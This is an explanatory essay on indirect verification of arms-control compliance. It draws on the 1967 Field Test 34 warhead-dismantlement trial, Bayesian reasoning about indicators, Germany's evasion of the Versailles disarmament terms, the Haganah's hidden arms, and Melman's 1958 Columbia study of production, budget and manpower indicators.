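# Indirect verification of arms-control compliance when no non-intrusive test exists

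## What indirect verification is and what an indicator can prove

Indirect verification means judging whether a party is complying with an agreement by looking for what a forbidden activity would need or cause, such as plans, staff, buildings, purchases or exercises, instead of examining the activity itself. States resort to it when inspectors cannot check for the forbidden activity without seeing secrets, or cannot distinguish it from permitted work. How far it can replace direct inspection depends largely on what the agreement forbids.

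Monitoring is the collection of evidence about compliance, and verification is the judgement based on that evidence. Direct inspection means examining the forbidden item or activity, usually on site. An indirect indicator is anything observable that a forbidden activity needs or causes. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide for the US Congress, distinguishes monitoring from the steps that follow it. Analysts sort and compare the data, and then political leaders decide whether the result amounts to a violation and how much risk they will accept. Woolf treats this last step as a political judgement because the data nearly always leave some uncertainty.

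A non-intrusive test is a check that settles compliance without exposing secrets the inspected party is entitled to keep. Such a test would make most indirect verification unnecessary. *Verification*, a mid-1980s book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), largely avoids the word "non-intrusive" because satellites and signal interception also reach deep into a state's affairs. It compares the state to a homeowner whose telephone, post, visitors and bank account somebody watches without ever stepping onto the property. Here, though, whether a legitimate secret gets out matters more than whether an inspector crosses a border.

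### Why there may be no such test

Permitted and forbidden work sometimes look alike, a problem usually called dual-use. Growing a dangerous microbe takes much the same laboratory whether the purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. Civil nuclear power has a milder form of the problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states without nuclear weapons use their reactors and materials peacefully, spends enormous resources on countries that will almost certainly never cheat. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and a London verification centre (VERTIC), explains that such a system has to be based on capabilities, since any state with the technology could misuse it.

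Other agreements forbid an act that cannot be observed until it happens. A government that has promised never to use nuclear weapons first may have the same missiles and crews as one that has made no such promise, in which case even an inspector with complete access to both would find no difference.

Sometimes a decisive test exists, but carrying it out would reveal the information that the inspected side most wants to protect. Nuclear warheads are the clearest case, and one for which there is experimental evidence.

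### Field Test 34

In the 1960s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union each destroy some nuclear weapons in front of foreign inspectors and transfer the material to peaceful uses. The United States would transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and the Soviet Union 40,000. The US government held a trial to find out whether inspectors would believe what they saw and what they would learn in the process. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) is the final report on that trial. It stayed secret until the agency released most of it under a freedom-of-information request, as *The 1969 ACDA Study on Warhead Development* (von Hippel, 1990) recounts.

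The trial came out of Project Cloud Gap, which, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, the agency and the Defense Department ran jointly from 1963 to try out disarmament measures in practice. Between June and October 1967 four identical batches of weapons passed through four US nuclear plants. Forty were real weapons due for retirement and 32 were fakes. The 26 inspectors, nearly all of them serving officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry, had ten days of training. They worked in teams of two or four, and each team examined the weapons at one of four levels of access. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010), set out the levels phase by phase; for the weapons themselves they came to this:

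| Access to the weapons | Real weapons called correctly | Fakes called correctly | Classified items exposed over the whole exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only: size, weight, surface features | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Also a look through access doors, and Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Also neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Also X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 |

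The high scores on real weapons owe a lot to a rule that inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubt. The percentages also depend on the fakes, which the agency designed so that each increase in access should expose one more type and no level of access should expose the fourth. Still, neither the rule nor the choice of fakes easily explains why inspectors judged more accurately when they had more access. The size of the team made little difference.

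It also meant more leaks. (The 112 items include repeats; 60 were distinct, against 33 at the lowest level.) Inspectors worked out the dimensions of nuclear components from empty shipping containers, which were unclassified on their own. One team picked up a tiny sample of radioactive material in a room that staff had already cleaned, and analyzing it revealed another secret. Nobody had tried to hide anything, so the totals overstate what a careful host would lose. The agency estimated that a purpose-built facility would cut the exposure to one item at the lowest level, where inspection is worth least, but would still leave 59 items exposed at the X-ray level.

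No team had complete access in the field. Afterwards, five teams from the nuclear laboratories judged the same weapons on paper, and they identified every weapon correctly when they received the data that full access to the disassembly would have given. The agency also asked weapons experts to score how much each level of access would be worth to a foreign power. An outside look averaged about 9 points, the X-rays 97 and complete access 445.

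In *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo written a month after the field work ended, Atomic Energy Commission staff doubted that anything short of detonating the weapons would give positive assurance that they were real. They thought detonating them was neither acceptable nor sensible. According to the memo, the US government had avoided the problem by deciding that it did not matter whether the weapons were real, provided that the agreed amount of uranium and plutonium was transferred.

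Verification then depends entirely on measuring the material, the task at which the inspectors did worst. In laboratories that the host controlled, plant staff tampered with 187 measuring operations, and inspectors caught seven, mostly because of faulty equipment or human error. In one case, a technician mentioned in front of them that someone had changed a part of an instrument the night before. Three professional laboratory scientists, brought in at the end, caught none of the twelve tricks tried on them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspectors would need complete control of the laboratory.

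### Plans, staff, buildings and training

One less noticed result bears directly on indirect verification. The inspectors in 1967 were convinced that the four plants had the equipment and staff to take nuclear weapons apart. They were right. Yet nearly half of the objects going through those plants were fakes. Good evidence about a facility told them what the host could do, and left open what the host was doing. (All four plants were genuine, so the trial gives no idea whether inspectors would have spotted a sham one.)

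The same gap between capability and intent affects indirect indicators generally, though unevenly. They fall into four families.

Planning covers budgets, orders, target lists, research programmes and the minutes of meetings. It provides the most direct evidence of intent, and a signed order to build a forbidden weapon is about as strong as evidence gets. But general staffs also write plans for wars that nobody intends to start. A few people can write a plan and keep it hidden, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Plans are also poor evidence of capability, because they cannot be carried out without people and equipment.

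Staffing means who works on what, and how many people do so. If an activity depends on scarce specialists, their number limits its scale. Specialists who stop publishing and move to an unnamed institute may also hint at its purpose, but they would do the same for a secret project that the agreement permits. Compartmentation, or organising work so that few of the people involved know its purpose, further weakens staffing indicators because the staff may be unable to say what they are working on. But each extra recruit adds to the chance that an insider reports the violation.

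Infrastructure is the family of indicators most visible to satellites. It includes buildings, power lines, test ranges, and the large purchases that go into them. Because it takes time to build and is hard to move, it provides good evidence of capability and often early warning. It is weak evidence of intent, and close to useless for that purpose in dual-use cases. The exception is equipment with only one plausible use. In Field Test 34, for example, the fixtures that plant workers used to hold particular weapons during disassembly fitted those weapons so closely that they revealed classified dimensions. An inspector would have learned almost nothing from a general-purpose crane in the same room.

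Unlike buildings, personnel training (instruction and exercises) shows that an organisation is ready to act now. It also gives some information about intent, since people mostly rehearse what their superiors expect to order. But attackers and defenders share many drills. Soldiers practise in protective suits whether they plan to use poison gas or fear it, and a large manoeuvre can resemble the opening of an attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops in advance, which SIPRI counts among the measures against misinterpretation and false alarms.

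### How far one indicator should move a judgement

According to SIPRI, analysts who investigate a suspicious event usually end up with a probability that it is a violation. Bayes' rule gives how much each piece of evidence should change that probability. In a hypothetical example, there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating before any monitoring, and a certain indicator appears in 80% of cheating cases and 20% of honest ones.

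In a hypothetical group of 1,000 states in that position, 100 cheat and 900 comply. The indicator appears in 80 of the cheating states and 180 of the compliant ones. So 260 states show the indicator, and 80 of them, or about 31%, are cheating. Of the 740 states that do not show it, 20, or just under 3%, are cheating.

The strength of the indicator lies in its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observation is if the party cheats than if it complies. Here that is 80 divided by 20, or 4. The rule is shortest in odds:

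odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is the same 31%. When the indicator does not appear, the ratio is 20 divided by 80, and the odds fall to 1 to 36.

So even when a fairly strong indicator appears, the state is still more likely to be complying than cheating. Of the 260 alarms, 180 are false alarms, in which the indicator appears although the state complies. The 20 cheating states that don't show the indicator are missed violations. A verifier can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger signs before reacting, but as SIPRI points out, that also makes the system less sensitive to real violations.

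A second indicator of the same strength helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that among cheating states, and separately among honest ones, seeing one indicator doesn't change the probability of seeing the other. Of the 80 cheating states that show the first indicator, 64 then also show the second, as do 36 of the 180 honest states. So 64 of the 100 states that show both are cheating, and the probability of cheating rises from 31% to 64%.

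Suppose instead that the first indicator is an analyst's report of a new building, and the second is a newspaper story based on that report. Once the report exists, the story follows in perhaps 95% of cheating cases and 90% of honest ones. The story's likelihood ratio is therefore barely above 1, and it raises the probability of cheating only from 31% to 32%. Ten such stories would look like a lot of evidence but would add very little to the one report.

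The same arithmetic applies to the two standard weaknesses of indirect indicators. If the indicator is dual-use and 70% of honest states also show it, seeing it raises the probability of cheating only from 10% to about 11%. If a cheat can hide it, so that it appears in 30% of cheating cases instead of 80%, its absence lowers the probability only from 10% to about 9%.

The 10% starting point is the least certain number in the example because nobody can measure it. An official who starts at 1% and sees the first indicator should end near 4%, while a colleague who starts at 50% should end at 80%, so the two can agree on what every photograph shows and still disagree about whether to accuse anyone.

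### What counts as adequate, and for which purpose

No monitoring system detects every violation, so governments have settled for adequate verification, which means being able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. American officials have usually called much the same idea "effective" verification. According to Woolf, they wanted to be confident that they could detect such a violation and offset the threat. UNIDIR and VERTIC set a lower standard, a "reasonable chance" of detection.

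Whether a violation is significant depends on the weapon and on the relationship between the parties. A few hundred undeclared tanks might change nothing between two large armies, but a few undeclared warheads could decide a crisis in a world that had given up nuclear weapons. Timing matters as much as size, and the strongest case for indirect indicators is that they can appear early. Construction, recruitment and training come before the forbidden act, sometimes by years, while an inspector who waits to find the finished weapon may find it too late.

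A system can also deter cheating even if it is far from certain to detect it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency regarded seven detections in 187 attempts as a substantial risk for an evader. The detection rate was only 4%, but if each attempt carried that risk independently, an evader would have an even chance of being caught within about eighteen attempts. That assumption is doubtful because several of the seven detections followed from faults that the hosts then corrected, and the tricks worked better as the trial went on.

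Adequacy for detection also doesn't specify whether the evidence must prove a violation or establish compliance. A single find can prove a violation. Under a total ban, such as the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, one banned missile in the wrong place would have been enough. Establishing compliance means showing that every site, declared or not, complies for as long as the agreement lasts.

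In Field Test 34, when inspectors used X-rays, their verdict of "fake" was much stronger evidence than their verdict of "real". They called 62% of the fakes and 5% of the real weapons fake, so a verdict of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favour of cheating. They called 95% of the real weapons and 38% of the fakes real, so a verdict of "real" had a ratio of only 2.5 in favour of honesty. At the lowest level of access, a verdict of "real" was worthless as evidence of honesty, since the inspectors gave it to 97% of the fakes and 85% of the real weapons.

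Evidence of compliance is mostly of that weaker kind, a series of searches that found nothing. If three independent indicators of the strength used above all fail to appear, a 10% suspicion falls below 0.2%. But independence is much harder to assume when indicators are absent than when they appear, because a government that decides to cheat will try to hide the plans, the recruitment, the construction and the exercises together, and one successful effort at secrecy can explain why every search found nothing.

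## Inspecting for secret armies and arms, 1919–1948

After the First World War the Allies tried to disarm Germany by forbidding preparations for war as well as weapons. The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, limited the army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. It also contained rules for all four families of indicators. With articles numbered as in HistoryCentral's *Peace Treaty of Versailles*, the main ones were these:

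| Family | Articles | What Germany had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 160, 178 | No General Staff; no measures of mobilisation |
| Staffing | 160, 173–175 | At most 4,000 officers, 300 of them in the war ministries; no conscription; 12 years' service for soldiers and 25 for new officers |
| Infrastructure | 168 | Arms production only in factories the Allies had approved; closure of the rest |
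| Personnel training | 176, 177, 179 | Only enough military schools to supply the permitted units with officers; no military activity in schools, shooting clubs or veterans' societies; no military missions abroad |

The General Staff had planned Germany's wars. Article 160, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, required Germany to dissolve it "and all similar organisations" and barred Germany from bringing it back "in any form".

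The 12-year term imposed on German soldiers kept the country from building a reserve. With 96,000 soldiers each serving 12 years, about 8,000 trained men would return to civilian life each year. One-year terms would release 96,000 a year, and within a decade Germany could call up nearly a million.

These rules also made inspection easier in one respect. They banned the planning staff itself, so inspectors still had to identify such a staff but did not have to establish its purpose.

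### The control commissions

Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, for the army, the navy and aviation, oversaw compliance with the terms from January 1920. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a history written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describe how they worked. The military commission, under the French general Charles Nollet, had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks for the whole of Germany. One branch checked the number of soldiers, another the surrender of weapons and the conversion of factories, and another the fortifications. The officers could demand documents, visit barracks and works, and supervise the destruction of arms. They had no power to compel anyone, so if a German official refused, they had to ask the Allied governments to put pressure on Berlin.

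The inspectors' mandate covered only the clauses with a deadline, about half of the military terms. It excluded the bans on conscription and on military activity in clubs, which had no deadline.

The commissions also started late. Germany demobilised with no Allied inspectors present during the seven months between the signing of the treaty and its entry into force. Hundreds of thousands of weapons ended up with civilians, and the German authorities claimed to have destroyed others. The commissions therefore never had an agreed starting figure to subtract from. In September 1922 the Allies were still asking for a list of what Germany had owned at the armistice.

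Dual-use goods were another problem. General Francis Bingham, who headed the armaments branch, reported that sporting and military rifles required practically the same machinery. Nitrogen compounds could go into fertiliser or gunpowder. Bingham's colleague J. H. Morgan wondered whether a field kitchen counted as war material.

German liaison officers were supposed to help the inspectors but often delayed them. They said they needed higher authority, warned that a crowd might attack the inspectors, or failed to turn up. In late 1921 the managers of the Rockstroh factory near Dresden refused to let inspectors in. The inspectors returned with the police and found a doorway walled up so recently that the mortar had not set. The affair exposed 150 hidden gun tubes, according to Papers Past's *Germany and Disarmament*, a New Zealand newspaper's summary of a report in *The Times*.

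The military commission made its most thorough check in the autumn of 1924, with almost 800 visits in about six weeks. In January 1925 the Allies announced that Germany had revived the General Staff under another name and was giving recruits short periods of service. They also said it had not converted many arms factories, surrendered all its surplus weapons, demilitarised its police or passed the required laws. A fuller list in June contained several dozen charges under thirteen headings. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported that the commission also accused the Germans of hiding the military training of young people.

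### How Germany evaded the rules

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, kept the General Staff going by dividing its work among several offices of the army command and the defence ministry. No single office looked like a general staff, and the commissions did not uncover the arrangement until 1923 or 1924. British intelligence later found a clue in the ministry's telephone directory, which listed a "Generalstab" with a chief and four sections. The published army list left it out. General George Milne, the head of the British army, wrote in January 1930 that no single piece of this evidence was conclusive, but there was little doubt that at least the nucleus of the staff existed again.

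To get round the 12-year rule, the army signed men up for the full term and discharged them on various grounds after about three years. It also attached members of nationalist associations to regular units for short periods. The British military attaché in Berlin estimated that in 1929 the army had trained about 7,000 men more than the treaty allowed. That is close to the 8,000 men a year who would have left an army of the same size that followed the treaty.

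The German army went abroad for forbidden weapons. In March 1922 it signed a preliminary contract under which the Junkers company would build aircraft in the Soviet Union. The German and Soviet sides also negotiated over an air base and flight training, the production of shells and poison gas, and later tanks. The army later trained airmen and tank crews there. The inspectors' authority stopped at the German border, and the Allies did not know of the early arrangements, which came to light in 1926. The Guardian and Evening Star's *German Disarmament* (1927), a New Zealand editorial, took the reports of a Russian connection seriously because they came from the *Manchester Guardian*, which was not alarmist.

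At home, German soldiers practised with dummy tanks and guns. According to a French officer whose complaint Time reported, when the Germans were accused over the banned aircraft and poison gas, they replied that all modern armies had these weapons, so German troops needed to be familiar with them even if they could not use them. That is a reasonable argument for defensive gas drill, but Milne reported ample evidence that the army was also training to use gas offensively.

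Much of what is known about hidden production comes from a paper by the statistician E. J. Gumbel, which Melman (1958) published and summarised in *Inspection for Disarmament*. Some factories made arms as a small part of otherwise ordinary work, and others were underground. Germans hid weapons in hollow walls and in freight wagons that travelled from station to station. German firms also worked abroad. A design office in The Hague, with money from the German navy, kept up the skills needed to build submarines. Burns and Urquidi suspect that this kind of work abroad was legal.

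Gumbel thought illegal production on this scale was impossible without the complicity of at least part of the government. Seeckt wrote in 1922 that even the official knowledge of the government "must be entirely excluded" from his dealings with the Soviet Union. Later historians found that the leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew at least roughly what the army was doing, and some helped. Bergien (2008), in *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service*, found wide support for the secret preparations well below the cabinet, at both national and local level.

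### The search for the Haganah's arms

Melman's other case is the Haganah, the underground army of the Jewish community in Palestine under British rule. According to Lieutenant Colonel Gershon Rivlin's paper, the Haganah made small arms, grenades and mortars in a network of workshops, each with anywhere from a handful of workers to more than a hundred. It smuggled in heavier weapons. Its headquarters looked like ordinary business offices.

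The British in Palestine had far more power than the commissions in Germany. They governed a small territory and could search it with an army, a police force and a civil service. They inspected roads, ports and airports, and they searched whole neighbourhoods house by house under curfew. Yet according to Melman, they found no more than 1% of the arms the Haganah made or imported.

Melman gives that figure in his general report without a calculation. It almost certainly comes from the people who hid the arms. Besides Rivlin's paper, Melman relied on what former workshop operators told him when he went there to check the story, and he gives no British count of seizures for comparison. The Haganah's veterans were well placed to know, because they knew what they had made as well as what they had lost, while the British knew only what they had seized. But the veterans had good reason to make the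 searches look ineffective. It is also unclear whether the 1% refers to guns, rounds or tonnes. Melman says the British tried hardest after the Second World War, so a figure for the whole period would partly reflect years when they made less effort.

The 1% figure is therefore a poor measurement, but it is more credible as a rough description because the Haganah kept its workshops running and its army supplied. Even if the British had found ten times as much, the Haganah would have kept nine-tenths of its weapons.

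Searchers who seize only a small share of hidden arms can still have a high chance of detecting that some exist. If an underground keeps its arms in 300 separate caches, and searchers have an independent 1% chance of finding each one, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. One cache would prove a violation of a total ban, but the British wanted to disarm the underground, and seizing one cache would fall far short of that. They already suspected, as Melman points out, that the Haganah had a production system, and were trying to locate it.

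### Melman's three conditions

Melman concluded from the two cases that secret arms production can succeed only under three conditions. It needs a core group so committed to a cause that its members will accept personal risk. A substantial part of the population, including a government or something that acts like one, must support that group and shield it from the inspectors. The people doing the work must also learn to make it look ordinary.

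Gumbel's own list seems to have been similar. RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018), an unsigned extract that is apparently the opening of his paper, lists popular backing, a dedicated group and adequate technical methods.

Melman's comparison is limited because both undergrounds succeeded and he had no failed one to set against them. A committed core group is probably just as common among conspiracies that the police break up quickly. The shield does more to explain the difference between his two cases. In Palestine, the Haganah's leaders told Melman that they knew of no proven British agent in their ranks, though they could have missed some. In Germany, many people regarded helping the Allied inspectors as treason, but part of the population was hostile to rearmament, and much more information got out.

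Neither population had freely accepted the rules that the inspectors were enforcing. Germany signed the treaty as a defeated power, and the Haganah had not signed any agreement. People might be more willing to report violations of an agreement that their own government had negotiated and that bound its rivals equally. Melman was hopeful about this, but he also saw that a government that rules by terror could force people to keep quiet about a programme they resented.

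### Detection without enforcement

The three conditions did not keep Germany's programme hidden very well. Burns and Urquidi, relying on other historians' research in captured German documents, concluded that the inspectors had uncovered every significant violation. That is probably too generous, because their book also says the Allies did not know about the early dealings with the Soviet Union. They also concede that people who break treaties may not record everything. Still, the Allies knew about the staff, the short-term recruits, the nationalist associations and many of the factories.

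The Allies kept learning about German violations after the inspection commissions left in January 1927. Milne's 1930 report covered eight kinds of violation. It was strong on staffing and training, which involved thousands of people, and much weaker on secret production and plans for industrial mobilisation. A committee under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch found violations by reading German newspapers and trade catalogues, one of which openly advertised military aircraft. There were also false alarms. *Germany's Arms*, an October 1932 newspaper item on Papers Past that cites *The Times*, reports that a supposed "artillery park" in the Netherlands was scrap iron, but calls the French accusations well founded in general.

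The Allies could not agree on what the evidence meant. At San Remo in April 1920, the British and Italian prime ministers argued that Germany was in chaos and could not meet its obligations in time. The French premier, Alexandre Millerand, had much the same facts but thought Germany was cheating. The inspectors were divided as well. Bingham believed that the German government was anxious to disarm, while the fortifications branch saw calculated delay. Counting more rifles could not settle the disagreement, because rifles would go uncollected whether the government was unable or unwilling to collect them.

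The Allies got results when they acted together. In May 1921 they jointly threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and by that autumn Germany had carried out most of the terms. When France and Belgium occupied it in January 1923 over unpaid reparations, without British support, Germany stopped cooperating and inspection largely ceased for nearly two years. Rewards worked better for a while. In 1925, with the Allies offering to withdraw their troops from the Cologne area, the Krupp company finally began to demolish its great gun works.

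By then Britain wanted the inspections to end. The Allies left Cologne without resolving the dispute over the General Staff, and a year later they dissolved the military commission, although Germany was still modernising fortifications in the east. Responsibility passed to the League of Nations, which never carried out an inspection. When Foch's committee reported new violations, the British representative refused to sign any protest, arguing that violations were now the League's concern.

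There was a case for overlooking Germany's violations. Burns and Urquidi estimate that those up to 1932 added little to German strength. The legal army mattered more, because Seeckt had turned his 100,000 carefully chosen men into the core of a much larger force. Perfect compliance would have left that core in place. Milne, after listing all the violations he knew of, still thought the German army was no menace to the peace of Europe.

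In March 1935 Hitler announced that he was bringing back conscription and more than tripling the army. Three months later Britain signed an agreement with him that in effect ended the treaty's naval limits as well.

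## The 1958 Columbia study of production, budgets and manpower

The papers on Germany and Palestine belonged to a larger study, the first broad test of indirect indicators. Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, began it in January 1957 with about twenty contributors. They asked how inspectors could tell whether a country had stopped making all major weapons. They used only published information and treated the United States as the country being inspected, partly so that Americans could judge what they would be proposing to other countries.

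Melman concluded that workable inspection was possible, meaning inspection that would make evasion extremely difficult. He did not think any system could guarantee perfect compliance.

### The labour in a secret missile force

Melman put the force needed to devastate any large country at 200 to 400 large missiles, on the assumption that about half would fail or be intercepted. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million in quantity production, and an hour of labour, with overheads, about $5. The rest is arithmetic:

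- $2,000,000 ÷ $5 an hour = 400,000 man-hours per missile
- 400,000 man-hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = 200 man-years per missile
- 200 man-years × 200 to 400 missiles = 40,000 to 80,000 man-years

He thought the plotters would have about two years, so 20,000 to 40,000 people would be working on the missiles at any one time. Each missile had 20,000 to 30,000 parts that had to be made, tested, assembled, moved and stored. He worried that biological weapons were the exception, because they need no such industry.

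The estimate divides the whole price of a missile by the cost of labour, so it also counts the people who made the steel and generated the electricity. Most of them would be doing their normal jobs and would notice nothing. The number of people who could reveal the plot is therefore much smaller, though the $2 million leaves out research, new factories and the warhead. Melman claimed only that the estimate was right to within an order of magnitude.

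The estimate also depends on a total ban. In 1956 about 15% of the American labour force worked on military orders, and 40,000 extra missile workers would have been hard to pick out among them. They would stand out much more in a country where nobody was supposed to be making missiles.

### Machines, materials and photographs

The contributors went through the missile part by part. Their findings, as Melman reports them, come to this:

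| What the missile needs | Who else used it in 1958 | Value as an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscopes and accelerometers with parts accurate to millionths of an inch | Automatic pilots used cruder ones, which many plants made | Good: few plants had the machine tools, vibration-proof mounts and dust-free rooms |
| Airframes of heat-resistant alloys, using metals such as titanium and niobium | High-performance aircraft | Fair, together with other signs |
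| Pumps and valves for very cold or corrosive liquid fuels | Few other users | Fair |
| Solid-fuel rocket motors | Simple enough for many firms to make | Poor |
| Guidance electronics | Radio shops sold the components | Poor |
| Liquid oxygen, petrol, alcohol, nitric acid, nitrocellulose | Ordinary commerce | Poor |
| High-energy fuels such as boranes | Nobody | Good, if the evader uses them |

A part can reveal missile production only if no civilian product needs the same performance, so its value as an indicator changes with civilian industry. Computers had already lost their value because transistors and compact construction were making factory and laboratory machines more like airborne ones. Melman expected that airliners might one day need gyroscopes as precise as a missile's, in which case gyroscopes, the best indicator in the table, would lose their value too.

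An evader can also choose a missile that is harder to detect. Boranes would expose a rocket programme, but a solid-fuel missile needs neither them nor the special pumps. Copying a proven design would avoid the development work, the stage at which Henry Burlage, who wrote the paper on engines, thought inspectors had their best chance. Inspectors would still have the gyroscopes and the airframe to look for, but a missile aimed at a city can be less accurate, so its gyroscopes can be less precise.

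According to Walter Levison's paper, aerial photographs could show details a foot across and were good at finding large factories and massed troops. But he compared finding an underground launch site to spotting manhole covers from 50,000 feet. Photographs could therefore help inspectors while missiles were being built, but would be almost useless afterwards.

L. S. Penrose suggested looking for the health precautions that nuclear work required. Workers who handled radioactive material wore film badges and had regular blood tests, and an accident would send people to hospital with recognisable symptoms. But hospitals and research laboratories took many of the same precautions, and a disciplined organisation could treat its own casualties.

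### Registers of scientists

Melman also wanted inspectors to sample registers of technical personnel and the alumni lists of technical schools, and find out what people in crucial occupations were doing. A cluster of them at one plant or laboratory would be a reason to look at it more closely.

In theory, a small random sample of engineers can reveal a secret programme, but convincing cover stories make this much less likely. If the programme employs 2,000 of the 100,000 engineers on a register, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If nine in ten of those 2,000 have a cover story that satisfies the inspectors, the chance of the sample including one without such a story is only about 26%.

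Some people working on a secret arms programme would not even have to lie to inspectors, because compartmentation would keep them from knowing its purpose. Melman pointed out that American firms often compartmented their work and that the wartime atomic bomb project had done so on a huge scale. He wanted every government to give the inspectors a list of all the places where it kept work confidential, for whatever reason. The list would narrow the search, but a cheating government could leave a place off it.

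Disarmament would make this indicator less reliable for a while. Defence budgets paid for 30% of all American scientific research in 1956, and cutting them would send many specialists to new jobs. A missile engineer's sudden change of employer might be suspicious in normal times, but it would mean very little during this period.

### Budgets

Secret weapons cost money, so government accounts may contain evidence of them. The League of Nations had tried to use such accounts at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932. The conference considered limiting military spending as well as weapons, because many delegates feared that a government bound by limits on its weapons would spend more on improving the ones it was allowed.

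The League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933), the result of thirteen months' work, proposed that every state enter its military payments on one standard form, the Model Statement. A second table would show how each figure was derived from the state's published accounts. The statements might not arrive until fourteen months after the end of the financial year. Only 29 of the 60 states at the conference sent all the documents the committee wanted, but those 29 accounted for 90% of the world's military spending.

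In June 1933 the committee's parent body reported its members' agreed findings. According to the League of Nations' *Report of the National Defence Expenditure Commission to the General Commission* (1933), the states examined so far could produce practically complete spending totals, but many could not give verifiable figures for each of the three armed services or for army and navy equipment. That is a serious gap, because a government could keep its total constant while moving money from soldiers' pay into weapons.

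The totals also could not show which of two countries was better armed. The League of Nations committee gave an example in which Britain and France each spent the same amount in its own currency two years in a row. British spending measured in francs would appear to have fallen by 26.5%, because the pound had dropped after Britain left the gold standard.

Comparing one country's figures from year to year was more useful, but spending and armaments could still move in opposite directions. For example, a state that finishes building a fortress can spend part of the former construction money on guns for it, so its budget shrinks while its armaments grow.

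Eighteen delegations thought the conference could apply a spending limit immediately. Germany, Italy and four others wanted four or five years of published figures first, and complained that some states were up to nineteen years behind with their accounts. Britain reserved its opinion. Melman wrote that the League's experts had recommended the system as workable, which makes the outcome sound more settled than it was. In December the technical committee produced a draft for publishing the figures, the League of Nations' *Instruments necessary for the Application of a System of Publicity* (1933). The conference ended without a treaty.

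Nobody ever tried the method on a government that meant to cheat, and it would probably have worked badly, because its supervisors would have started from published accounts. If a finance ministry had disguised a payment in those accounts, it would still have been disguised in the Model Statement.

Jesse Burkhead's paper for the Columbia study examined how a government could hide spending in the American federal budget. Officials had discretion over some funds, could transfer money between accounts, and could spread the cost of one activity over several unrelated headings. Although the American budget was relatively open, Burkhead estimated that officials could readily hide up to $100 million in these ways, and more with increasing difficulty.

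The 200 to 400 missiles would cost $400 million to $800 million over two years, so each year's spending would be two to four times Burkhead's figure. Melman thought a government could hide that too. (He compares the government's budget to that of the United Nations, but probably meant the United States.) But his figure covers only manufacturing the missiles, so the evader would also have to hide the cost of the warheads and any new factories.

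The United Nations revived the League's idea in 1980, when the General Assembly asked states to report their military spending every year on a standard form. Reporting is voluntary, many governments don't take part, and nobody audits the returns. The reports have made some military budgets easier to follow, which may reassure neighbours, but they don't stop a government from leaving a programme out.

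An audit by outsiders would be difficult even if the host country cooperated. The US Defense Department did not have a full financial audit until 2018, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Audit* (2018) says it was expected to require about 1,200 auditors and cost $367 million. Legitimately secret budgets could also hide a great deal of spending. An article in Rolling Stone gives the American intelligence appropriation for 2019 as $81.1 billion, divided into two programmes. Melman's missile force, adjusted for inflation, would have cost roughly 2% to 4% of that a year. The same article claims that a federal accounting rule, SFFAS 56, allows officials to falsify public financial reports to protect secrets. This is one journalist's reading of the rule, but it describes much the same problem as Burkhead's.

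### Working out what a factory has already made

Everything so far concerns new production. A government could also hide weapons it made legally before the agreement began. The Allies had faced this problem in Germany.

Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein tested a possible solution in a factory in the American Midwest that made a precision motor-driven product. They wanted to observe the plant for a limited period and derive an equation linking its output to inputs such as water or electricity. An inspector could then put old utility records into the equation to estimate the plant's output in earlier years, and compare the estimate with the declared stock. This appealed because plants record such inputs routinely, perhaps automatically, so the records might be harder to fake than a list of weapons.

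According to Melman, the error could easily be too large for checking a declared stockpile, partly because the factory kept getting more productive through many small changes in its methods. If a plant now makes ten units for every 1,000 kilowatt-hours but used to make eight, the equation would overestimate its earlier output by 25%. An honest government would then seem to have hidden a fifth of the estimated total.

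Derman and Klein also saw how a cheat could defeat the method. If one unit in ten had always left the factory unrecorded, and still did during the observation period, the equation would fit only the nine recorded units. Applied to the old records, it would again give nine units for every ten made, which would match the false declaration.

Even a much more accurate equation might not have been enough. If a country had made 5,000 missiles, a 5% error would amount to 250 missiles, within the range Melman thought sufficient to devastate a large country. He also considered checking serial numbers and military inventories, but a government could forge those. He concluded that the problem of checking past production remained "substantially unsolved". He thought early agreements might have to control new production while letting governments keep and register the weapons they already had.

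### The evasion teams

To test the proposals, Melman set up three teams and asked each to plan an evasion. The teams worked separately and included people from different occupations, but no soldiers or government officials. One looked mainly at secret production, another at preparations before inspection began, and the third at evasion by a second-rank power.

The teams thought complex weapons would be very difficult to produce secretly, even with ingenious methods. The team that studied preparations concluded that the evader's best chance was to hide weapons while the agreement was still coming into force, and Melman agreed. The team thought a whole weapons system could be in place before full inspection started, and that as few as six people could operate some systems.

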